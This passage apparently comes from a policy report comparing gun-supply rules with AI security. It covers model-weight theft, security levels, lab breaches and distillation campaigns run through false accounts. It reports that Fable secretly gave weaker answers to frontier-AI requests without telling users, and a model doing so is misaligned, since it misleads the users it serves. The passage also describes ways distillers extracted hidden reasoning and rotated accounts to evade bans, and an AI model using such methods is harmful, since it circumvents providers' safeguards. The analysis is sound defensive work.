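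The 20 percent figure is probably somewhat too high as a measure of criminals' new supply. The researchers had to infer which guns were home-made from police entries such as "unknown" for the manufacturer. Since 2019 California has also required owners to register home-made guns, so police could seize some just for being unregistered. The share was 13 percent among guns from violent crimes.

Home-made guns did not replace shop-bought ones. If a fifth of the guns recovered in 2021 were home-made, the other four-fifths still came to about 86 per 100,000 people, well above the total in 2010. Californians had bought handguns in record numbers, and both sources grew. Theft shrank as a source, and Laqueur and colleagues suggest that home-made guns may have made stealing one less necessary. So a new route can open quickly under strict rules, but the Californian figures can't show how many buyers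 moved to it because a dealer refused them.

Regulators then extended the rules to the products buyers had moved to. California began to require that parts pass through licensed dealers. In 2022 ATF issued a federal rule that widened the legal definition of a gun's *frame or receiver*, the part that houses its firing mechanism, to cover more unfinished parts and kits. According to ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*, the rule also requires dealers to put serial numbers on home-made guns that enter their stock. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, rejecting the argument that the Gun Control Act could never cover such kits but leaving room for disputes over particular products.

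The federal rule had no obvious early effect on recoveries of home-made guns. Police recovered 27,490 in 2023, the first full year after the rule, which was roughly two-fifths more than in 2021. That comparison relies on Braga's figure of a nearly 1,100 percent increase between 2017 and 2021. Some of the guns recovered in 2023 were probably made before the rule, and some of the growth may come from police looking harder for them. Braga wrote in January 2026 that it was still unclear whether the rule and similar state laws had worked.

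### Fewer new guns and less violence

None of the dealer studies establishes that fewer people were shot. The Milwaukee, Chicago and Detroit studies measured the flow of new guns. Braga and Pierce write that their Boston evaluation gives no firm evidence that supply-side enforcement had a measurable effect on violence. They advise cities to also run programmes that reduce the demand for guns.

The supply of new guns could fall without a matching fall in shootings. Friends and relatives on the South Side often lent or shared guns, so one gun could serve several people. Many young owners wanted a gun mainly to be seen with it, and a broken one served that purpose. Gangs account for a large share of shootings, and their members had the best connections and the oldest guns, so a shortage of new pistols would affect them last.

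The evidence on violence mostly compares places and laws rather than examining changes at dealers. *Homicide and geographic access to gun dealers in the United States* found that major cities with more licensed dealers per person had higher rates of gun homicide, while smaller cities and suburbs with more dealers had lower rates. The number of dealers is a crude measure of how carefully they sell. Takada and colleagues cite a systematic review that associated stronger state gun laws with fewer gun homicides overall, although the results for many types of law were inconclusive or contradictory.

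In California, firearm homicides rose by 52 percent between 2019 and 2021, while gun sales and the number of recently bought crime guns also rose. This evidence is suggestive but no better as a test, because the pandemic changed so much else in those years that the guns' contribution is hard to isolate.

Cook, Ludwig and colleagues interpret the available evidence as showing that friction in the underground market affects how often criminals use guns. Even if they are right, that is not enough to justify any particular dealer rule, which would also have to noticeably reduce the total number of armed offenders. In Chicago the flow of new guns fell by nearly half, but new guns are only part of the supply.

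### Rules about locking up the stock

The studies above don't isolate the effect of requiring gun shops to guard against burglary, which is the closest match to requiring AI labs to secure model weights. The Milwaukee shop changed what it sold, Chicago police tested whom dealers sold to, and McDougal and Campbell's main result covers compliance citations as a whole.

A shop-security rule could prevent only a small share of gun thefts. Owners and dealers reported more than a million guns stolen between 2017 and 2021, and according to ATF over 95 percent of the thefts were from private citizens, so even perfect security in every shop and delivery van would have prevented fewer than one theft in twenty. Thefts from dealers matter more in organised trafficking, as ATF's cases showed, and a single burglary can put a batch of new guns on the street. Such a rule might therefore reduce sudden local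 surges more than the overall number of stolen guns.

That ceiling does not apply to closed AI models. Millions of Americans keep guns in bedrooms and cars, where duties on dealers cannot prevent theft, but a thief who wants a closed model's weights has to get them from the developer or one of the few companies that host it.

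## Theft of model weights and research secrets

Whether a duty to secure weights can stop a thief depends mostly on who the thief is and how much they will spend.

### Five levels of security

Labs and regulators mostly discuss weight theft in terms taken from a 2024 RAND report. Based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, the report lists 38 ways to get at a lab's weights. Attackers had already used the great majority of these against real organisations. The methods fall into nine groups, which include exploiting software flaws, misusing staff passwords, tampering with a supplier's products, entering buildings, and bribing or blackmailing employees. Strong defences against one group do little against another, since each can be a separate route to the weights.

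RAND graded attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation and defined each security level by the grade of attacker it should hold off.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
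| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus the powers of a state |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus the powers of a state |

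Level 2 is good industry practice applied everywhere, and it assumes that no employee is working for the thief. Level 3 drops that assumption, so the lab keeps all copies of the weights in a few places, gives few people access, and makes them use software that hinders copying. Level 4 relies on limits built into the hardware, because a state intelligence service may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. At level 5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5. In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet reach level 5, and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

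Large weight files are easier to protect because they take longer to copy out. If hardware caps the traffic leaving a storage system at one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to get out, which gives the lab time to notice. The experts disagreed about whether this would work. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would fail and get in the way of legitimate users.

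By definition, a level 4 system can "likely thwart most standard operations" by leading state services, but a service that fails can try again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. For example, 30 attempts with a 2 percent chance each have a 45 percent chance of at least one success. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year, although they have many other targets.

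The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and disagreed about the top two. Some thought level 3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. The framework is therefore a better guide to stopping criminals than to stopping intelligence services.

### What labs and laws ask for now

RAND did not specify which models need which security level, so companies and lawmakers have had to decide. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying a standard to its strongest model that aims to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. This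 puts the standard near level 3.

The EU's code of practice asks signatories to name the attackers their security should stop. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, a standard that is also close to level 3. It must also cover any other attackers the company should expect, which a regulator could read to include state attackers. California's act names no level, so a lab that described protection against amateurs and kept to its description would apparently comply with the security part of the act. None of these texts is evidence that a lab has reached the level it aims for.

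### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A lab also has to protect what it knows about training models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the 2024 framework to these *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing to match the leader. (This overstates the value of secrecy, since much of the progress came from published research.)

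Model weights are one large file, but a research method may exist in code, slides, chat messages and the memory of everyone who has worked on it. Some of the most valuable methods are also short. An idea like the main one behind the *transformer*, the design used in most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A traffic cap that would delay the transfer of a two-terabyte file for weeks would not stop someone from sending a paragraph of text.

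Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a method. Most come from the earlier framework, but six are new, and several of these work because people can talk about a method or leave it on a screen. The new ones include approaching former employees, drawing staff out in conversation, and hiding cameras or microphones. The 20 participating experts considered human sources the most important threat. They also thought even amateurs could use some of the 44, because these depend on ordinary mistakes such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

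The main defence is to divide the research so that few people know all of it. At level 3 a lab would formally classify its documents and watch for unusual behaviour by its own staff. At level 5 researchers would work only in shielded buildings, could not travel freely and might have to live on site. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects, so these rules would slow their work, and companies that compete for staff would struggle to impose them.

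Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately. A stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to train models, but they can use it in every model they train afterwards. A criminal group might be able to run stolen weights on rented machines, but it could do little with a training method except sell it. A foreign developer with its own chips might well prefer the method. The theft of methods therefore mostly helps other companies and states develop their own models, and it helps criminals only indirectly, if one of those developers publishes its weights.

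California's security requirement covers unreleased weights and does not mention methods, so a lab could comply fully and still lose the knowledge that lets a competitor catch up. No law could stop all of this leakage. Researchers publish some of their work, and California, where most leading American labs are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

### What outsiders have taken

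The two best-known leaks of weights required no break-in, because the developer had already given copies to other people. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. RAND counts at least one of the two leaks, and perhaps both, as the permanent escape of a model that was then among the strongest in the world. Level 3 security addresses this kind of loss by keeping even authorised users from copying the file, but it cannot help once the developer has sent the file out.

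Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material in two incidents reported in 2026. In March it left drafts about an unreleased model open to the public, according to Fortune (2026). The company blamed human error in configuring the software for its web pages and said the drafts did not involve its AI systems or security architecture. It also included some internal source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Leak Did Not Expose Customer Data*.

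A report in April was more serious because it concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from the public. SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that members of an online forum reportedly got access with the credentials of a fellow member, who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They located the model with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. A person who described the group's activities said they kept using the model, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor. The group did not have the model's weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. The case shows a weakness in restricted releases, since every partner and contractor is another place where security can fail.

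In October the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*) and reached information including meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said that nobody had accessed source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it (AiSeek, 2026, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*).

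The same month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology. Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device, fired the engineer and said it had evidence of a plan to place others around the building. The company had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A microphone could easily pick up a description of a training method but not a weights file of several terabytes, so if the charge is true, the fact that no weights appear to have been taken is little evidence of what the device was for.

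No lab or government has publicly confirmed that anyone stole a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026. The best-known accusations against Chinese developers concern copying a model by training on its answers.

### How much an empty record shows

A criminal group that stole a leading model would probably sell it, post it or use it in ways that victims would notice. A state intelligence service would try to keep the theft secret. The absence of known thefts is therefore good evidence that criminals have not stolen such a model, but poor evidence that states have not.

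Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone looks at the record, that a theft has happened, and let $d$ be the probability that such a theft would have become public. If nothing has become public, the probability that a theft happened is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)} .$$

Suppose the prior probability of a theft, $p$, is 30 percent for both criminals and states. If nine in ten thefts by criminals become known, the absence of any known theft lowers the probability that criminals have committed one to about 4 percent. If one in ten thefts by states becomes known, the probability for states falls only to about 28 percent.

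These figures are invented, but there is good reason to think $d$ is low for states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intruders also tend to remain undetected inside a system for years, so a theft in 2025 might not be discovered until the end of the decade.

Labs do not always disclose the breaches they discover. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI had told its employees about the breach, but not the public or the FBI. California's reporting rule would not have required disclosure, because the hacker took no model weights and nobody was injured.

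Lawmakers could require labs to report confidentially to a government office every intrusion that reached weights or research. This would probably be a small burden on the labs, and regulators would have a count of known intrusions instead of a collection of news stories. The count would still miss thefts that the labs never noticed.

### What a duty adds to self-interest

A lab already has good reason to guard model weights and research secrets that were so expensive to develop, so a duty to protect them is useful only if it leads to more security than the lab would have bought anyway.

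Suppose a theft would cost the lab $L$ and everyone else $H$, and that spending $s$ on security lowers the probability of theft to $p_0e^{-s/k}$, where a larger $k$ means that security is more expensive. The lab minimises its total cost, $s + p_0e^{-s/k}L$, by spending until the probability falls to $k/L$. If it also had to pay for the harm to everyone else, it would spend until the probability fell to $k/(L+H)$. So if the harm to others is four times the lab's loss, the lab accepts a probability of theft five times the level that is best for society.

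The gap between $L$ and $H$ depends on who steals the model and how old it is. A competitor uses a stolen model to take customers from the lab, so the lab suffers much of the damage. A state service that uses one to break into foreign hospitals or power companies takes no customers, and the lab loses mainly some reputation, if the theft becomes public. A lab also has less reason to guard the weights of a model it has replaced, because it earns little from that model, but the old model may still be good enough to help with an attack.

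The leading labs probably reach the first two security levels out of self-interest. RAND's experts generally understood in 2024 that many organisations already had many of the measures in place, especially the basic ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the same may be true of the basic measures for protecting methods. A legal duty to reach level 2 would therefore change little at the largest labs, though it might improve security at a careless newcomer.

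The business case for security weakens from level 3 upward, where security measures begin to slow research. Level 4 includes a policy of putting leak prevention ahead of the company's other goals, which is hard to accept for a company racing to release its next model. A lab that accepted the delay alone would fall behind the others. A common rule removes that disadvantage among the labs it binds, but not against foreign competitors. It could also lead labs to start earlier on the strongest measures, some of which may take years because they require new hardware or changes to data centres.

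California's act does this only weakly, because each lab sets its own standard and the maximum penalty is almost certainly far below the cost of level 4. Its main effect is that a lab can no longer quietly abandon a security promise.

Compliance with a stricter law would have to be checkable. RAND presents its lists of measures as benchmarks, not as a compliance regime, and warns that a fixed list can distract a company from its particular weaknesses. A lab could apply every listed measure to its main servers and overlook an old copy of the weights on a less protected server.

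Deliberately attacking the lab is more informative. Level 3 calls for tests by an elite outside team that has seen the system's design and code, and level 4 for repeated attempts to get the weights out. A regulator that commissioned such tests would be doing roughly what Chicago's police did when they posed as criminals in suburban gun shops. Cathedral in effect ran such a test on Anthropic's business systems, and Anthropic shut down the access the same day.

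### Whether state services would succeed anyway

One objection is that the most capable thieves will get the weights whatever the labs do, and RAND's research gives this a good deal of support. Its researchers did not believe that a lab could use standard products and practices to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. They cited organisations that had suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, including several American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. States also reuse their tools, so one more operation costs them much less than the budgets in the table suggest.

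However, most of the people who might misuse a model do not work for a state service. Level 3 should stop many well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees, and no lab needs level 5 to stop them. Probably only states could use eight of the 38 methods, so a lab needs defences against those eight only if it wants to stop states too.

Security can also limit what states steal. Many intelligence agencies can mount a level 4 operation, but only a few countries can mount a level 5 operation, and they do so against only a handful of targets. A lab with level 4 security would keep out most agencies most of the time, and the remaining few would have to prioritize it over other targets.

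A state that steals a model's weights may lose them to someone else. The breaches of American intelligence agencies that RAND cites include the loss of the CIA's own hacking tools. Keeping states out therefore also gives some protection against criminals.

The reply that most thieves are not states is weaker if criminals can now do what only states could do in 2024. The grades rank attackers by their people, time and money, and AI agents reduce the need for all three. Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours to enter a leading lab's business systems. Cathedral's staff are security specialists, and the agents did not reach the weights, so this does not show that an ordinary gang could steal a model. But a lab that chose its defences to stop the criminals of 2024 should not assume that criminals are still at level 3. For the same reason, a law that names the attackers a lab must stop, as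 the EU code does, will probably stay useful longer than one that lists required measures.

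## False customers: distillation and resold access

Customers can extract a lot of capability from a closed model without access to its weights. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but Chinese developers have used the models heavily through accounts that appeared to belong to other people. This is the AI route most similar to a straw purchase.

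### How one model learns from another

Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) traces distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In that version, a weaker "student" model learns from the probabilities a stronger "teacher" model assigns to every possible answer, not only from the right answer. For example, probabilities of 70 percent for "wolf", 28 percent for "husky" and almost zero for "teapot" give the student more information than the label "wolf" alone.

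People who distil closed language models mostly have to work with text instead. They write many prompts in the area they want to improve, save the teacher's answers, discard the bad ones and train the student to produce the rest. They can also have the teacher score the student's answers for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores.

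The most valuable text is the *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes before its answer. Anthropic trained student models on traces from its Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student scored 80.4 percent after training on full traces and 71.8 percent after training on summaries. How much protection summarising gives depends on what the student would have scored without training on either. Summarising removed more than half of the benefit if that score was 65 percent, but only about a fifth if it was 40 percent.

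Toner told the senators that distillation speeds up or replaces certain phases of training, mainly by supplying training data. It cannot reproduce a whole model, so anyone training a model this way still needs chips, a great deal of other data and people who know how to train models, which rules out most criminal gangs.

Those who can use the copied exchanges may gain abilities well beyond the subjects they copied. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes in-house experiments in which student models gained dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. That is plausible, because a model uses its general reasoning on nearly every task, but Anthropic has a stake in the finding. Two months earlier, Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) had proposed that the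 US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test whether distillation adds to dangerous capabilities.

Distillation mostly does not copy the teacher's safeguards. Some are separate programs on the provider's servers that screen requests and monitor accounts, and a distiller never receives them. Others are the model's own tendency to refuse, but a collection of programming answers contains hardly any refusals for the student to imitate. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, but Anthropic says companies have released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to their abilities.

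### What Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies by comparing IP addresses and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

The three labs bought their access from resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make them harder to spot. A single distillation prompt can look like ordinary office work, such as a request for data analysis with complete reasoning. It becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

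Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Distillers may therefore start copying a publicly sold model's capabilities on the day it goes on sale.

The copying grew after this disclosure. By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs.

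| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
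| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | Not stated |

At its July rate, DeepSeek sent more requests in five hours than Anthropic had counted for it in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

The seventh lab, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to save customers' exchanges with the models.

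Resellers also give the capability itself to people who could not have bought it. Moonshot sells access to its own Kimi models, but over a ten-day period it passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 false accounts and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. One of these customers, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements. DeepSeek passed on requests from an IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency. Neither user seems to have known that the answers came from an American model.

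### How much of the progress this explains

Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. But she told the Senate that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, because Chinese researchers are inventive and companies can also get secrets through hacking and insiders.

Sokhansanj notes that, in the February figures, DeepSeek had sent far fewer requests than the other two labs, yet its models were among China's strongest. He suspects that its copying was close to normal industry practice, and points out that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. The September figures weaken this argument, since DeepSeek evidently later copied on a large scale. However, copying in July 2026 cannot explain the quality of models DeepSeek released before then.

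The number of exchanges is a crude measure of how much a distiller benefits. Anthropic says its own student models improved substantially with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. If so, much of what Alibaba took may have added little, and a lab that blocks most of a campaign may still let through enough exchanges to improve the distiller's model substantially.

### The accusation over Kimi K3

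Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that he described a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection while copying American models. He also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that he did not present evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into Kimi K3.

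Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

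Xian's answer is weaker than it sounds, because Fable came back on 1 July. Customers already had it before the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June led Anthropic to switch it off. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an Anthropic statement about changes to Fable's safeguards on 11 June. Developers also tend to use distilled data late in training, and MiniMax had redirected a running campaign in only a day. Moonshot could therefore have added some of Fable's answers to a nearly finished model, but it could not have built most of Kimi K3's ability that way.

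According to Anthropic's September findings, Moonshot sent over 23 million exchanges between May and July and extracted reasoning traces to train its models, but the campaign targeted Anthropic's Opus models. Zhipu is the only lab Anthropic describes as pursuing Fable. Because Anthropic holds the logs, its findings are good evidence that Moonshot copied Claude in the months around Kimi K3's release, but there is little public evidence that it copied Fable in particular.

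The US government has not punished anyone for distillation. The natural tool would be the Entity List, which lists foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. By June, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the administration had not listed anyone over distillation by mid-October.

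Congress has also moved slowly. In April, a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which provides for sanctions. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A bipartisan bill introduced in October would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

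Existing law fits the conduct badly. Sokhansanj argues that copying a model's answers infringes no copyright or patent and probably takes no trade secret, because any paying customer can see the same answers. He thinks prosecutors would do better with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, if a distiller used false identities to get back in after a lab had cut it off. He wrote that the trade secret case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence of that. By September Anthropic was reporting that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained hidden reasoning in full.

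### Do new accounts simply replace the banned ones?

Anthropic has reported that it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic also reported that Zhipu rotated its requests through 273 accounts.

Bans still help when distillers replace the banned accounts, but their speed matters more than their number. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A campaign of that size needs about 350 new accounts a day if each lasts ten days, and about 42,000 if each lasts two hours. Anthropic has shut down some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack, but no one has reported that it does so for most of them. A distiller could also send more exchanges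 through each account, but that would make the account easier to notice.

Anthropic's more effective step seems to have been changing what any account can get. Claude's interface had replaced the model's full reasoning with a coded reference that Claude could use to look it up later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into full text. Another lab tested over twelve thousand prompts, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

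Anthropic responded with *preserved thinking*, which stops customers from editing the part of a conversation before Claude's reasoning. At first it covered only accounts created after 31 August 2026, so older accounts could avoid it. According to Anthropic, it now covers every account using the API for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so a distiller cannot avoid it by opening another account. The gun shop in Milwaukee also had its effect by withdrawing a product from everyone rather than by screening its customers better.

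Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's safeguards together cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent, and describes the evidence as early. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as specifying that the reduction is in the amount of reasoning text. The figure covers only one company's models and does not measure whether the distillers' own models became worse. Distillers also have good reason to look for a new method, as they did after February.

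The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai, Zhipu's name outside China, did not release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November as planned. One person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said that new American limits on renting advanced chips abroad, in force since 19 November, could push the release into 2027.

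This is the most direct sign so far that controls on customers can delay a developer that American duties do not bind. But it is one anonymous account of one late model, and a company that missed a deadline may prefer to blame its rivals. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models several times its size.

### Who should have to check customers

Anthropic did all this without a law that required it, and says it gave up significant revenue by turning away distillers, who are paying customers. When one lab is careful on its own, some of the copying also moves to less protected models. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's hacking skills, found that the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to another American lab's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, because its staff judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Chicago's stings put pressure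 on a dozen gun shops at once, which left buyers with fewer places to go. A duty that covered every leading lab, including the older models each still sells, would likewise leave distillers with fewer models to copy.

Such a duty could require labs to check identities. Anthropic now makes some users prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened its checks on student, research and startup accounts, which false customers had exploited most. But MiniMax's shell company has no obvious link to its parent and might well pass such checks, as a straw buyer does.

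Labs can catch more false customers by looking at behaviour, provided they don't block too many honest ones. Anthropic says its filter against reasoning extraction wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. At that rate, up to ten thousand of every ten million honest requests could be wrongly blocked, and customers have had to pay for blocked requests since late September. Toner warned in April that many measures against distillation would flag legitimate activity.

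Anthropic had already made one mistake of this kind with Fable. In the document it published with the model, it disclosed that Fable would detect requests for help developing frontier AI models and give less effective answers without telling the user. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible, so users can see when a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction.

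Sharing evidence between labs is the least controversial measure. Distillers and resellers use several companies' models, so a list of suspicious accounts and payment details from one lab helps the others. Toner and Sokhansanj both favour this. But competitors who exchange customer information may worry about antitrust law, so Sokhansanj suggests official guidance or a narrow exemption. Labs are not asked to share this evidence under either the California act or the White House accord.

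### Selling to fewer people

The surest way to keep out false customers is to accept few customers. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the general public, and in September it reported that it had not seen any attempt to distil either. A distillation campaign needs thousands of accounts and looks like normal traffic only among many other customers, so it would be easy to spot among a few hundred approved organisations. Still, the lack of observed attempts is weaker evidence for restricting access than it appears, because distillers could get most of what they wanted from Opus with less trouble.

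A short list does not keep everyone out. The forum members who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials apparently wanted only to try the model, and a few people can do that without the millions of requests that a copying campaign would need.

A lab that sells a powerful model widely can still guard particular subjects, as Fable's safeguards on hacking show. They did not stop Zhipu from opening accounts, but they made the answers poor enough that Zhipu gave up on that subject. Such safeguards protect only the subjects the lab thought to guard, whereas a limited release protects the whole model. Programming and general reasoning remain available through a public model to anyone who pays, and those may be enough to improve a student model's dangerous skills.

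### Customers who used the model for harm

Anthropic's September report also describes people who used Claude directly for crime or espionage between December 2025 and August 2026. A group it links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had AI agents rebuild its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. Suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. A Chinese app studio ran over 20 dating apps, where it used about 4,700 Claude personas, advertised as real people, to chat with at least 25,000 users in two weeks.

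Anthropic says it disrupted each operation, but often after the damage was done. One attacker worked for about three weeks with an access key stolen from a victim. A stolen key makes the thief look like a customer who has already passed every check. Similarly, a burglar may steal a gun from an owner who passed a background check, but an AI provider, unlike a gun dealer, can cancel the key once somebody notices.

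Anthropic found no malicious hacking that involved Fable or Mythos. It credits the safeguards, but Fable was on sale only for the last part of the period. Anthropic also selected the cases it reported as notable, so they aren't evidence of what share of misusers it catches.

### What a gun dealer cannot see

A gun dealer sees the buyer once and has to decide on the spot. If the buyer then hands the gun to somebody else, the dealer finds out only if police recover and trace it, perhaps years later. A model provider receives every request for as long as the account exists and can cut off access at any point. Distillation is especially easy to detect this way because it needs so many requests. A company that wants 3 million answers a day stands out far more than a straw buyer who wants one pistol.

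A hacker or a fraudster needs far fewer requests, and a provider can read them all without recognising the crime. The instructions behind the dating personas looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic also examined 30 days of use linked to institutions of adversary states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

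A provider also cannot see where its customers send the answers they receive. When SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, honest users of another company's app may have written all the prompts, in which case no check on those users would have exposed SenseTime. Closing an account does not recover the answers already collected through it, and a developer that has trained a model on them can run that model on its own machines and publish its weights.

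## Open release and independent development outside the rules

Anyone who can download a model's weights doesn't need a stolen key or a false account to use it. Compliant labs' security and customer checks therefore protect only capabilities that nobody has published yet, and their value depends heavily on how far openly available models lag behind the labs' own.

### How to measure a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a simple method. He takes the day on which a model's weights became public and looks back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. If $F(t)$ is the best closed score on day $t$, and an open-weight model with score $s$ comes out on day $t_o$, the lag at release is

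$$t_o - \min\{t : F(t) \ge s\}.$$

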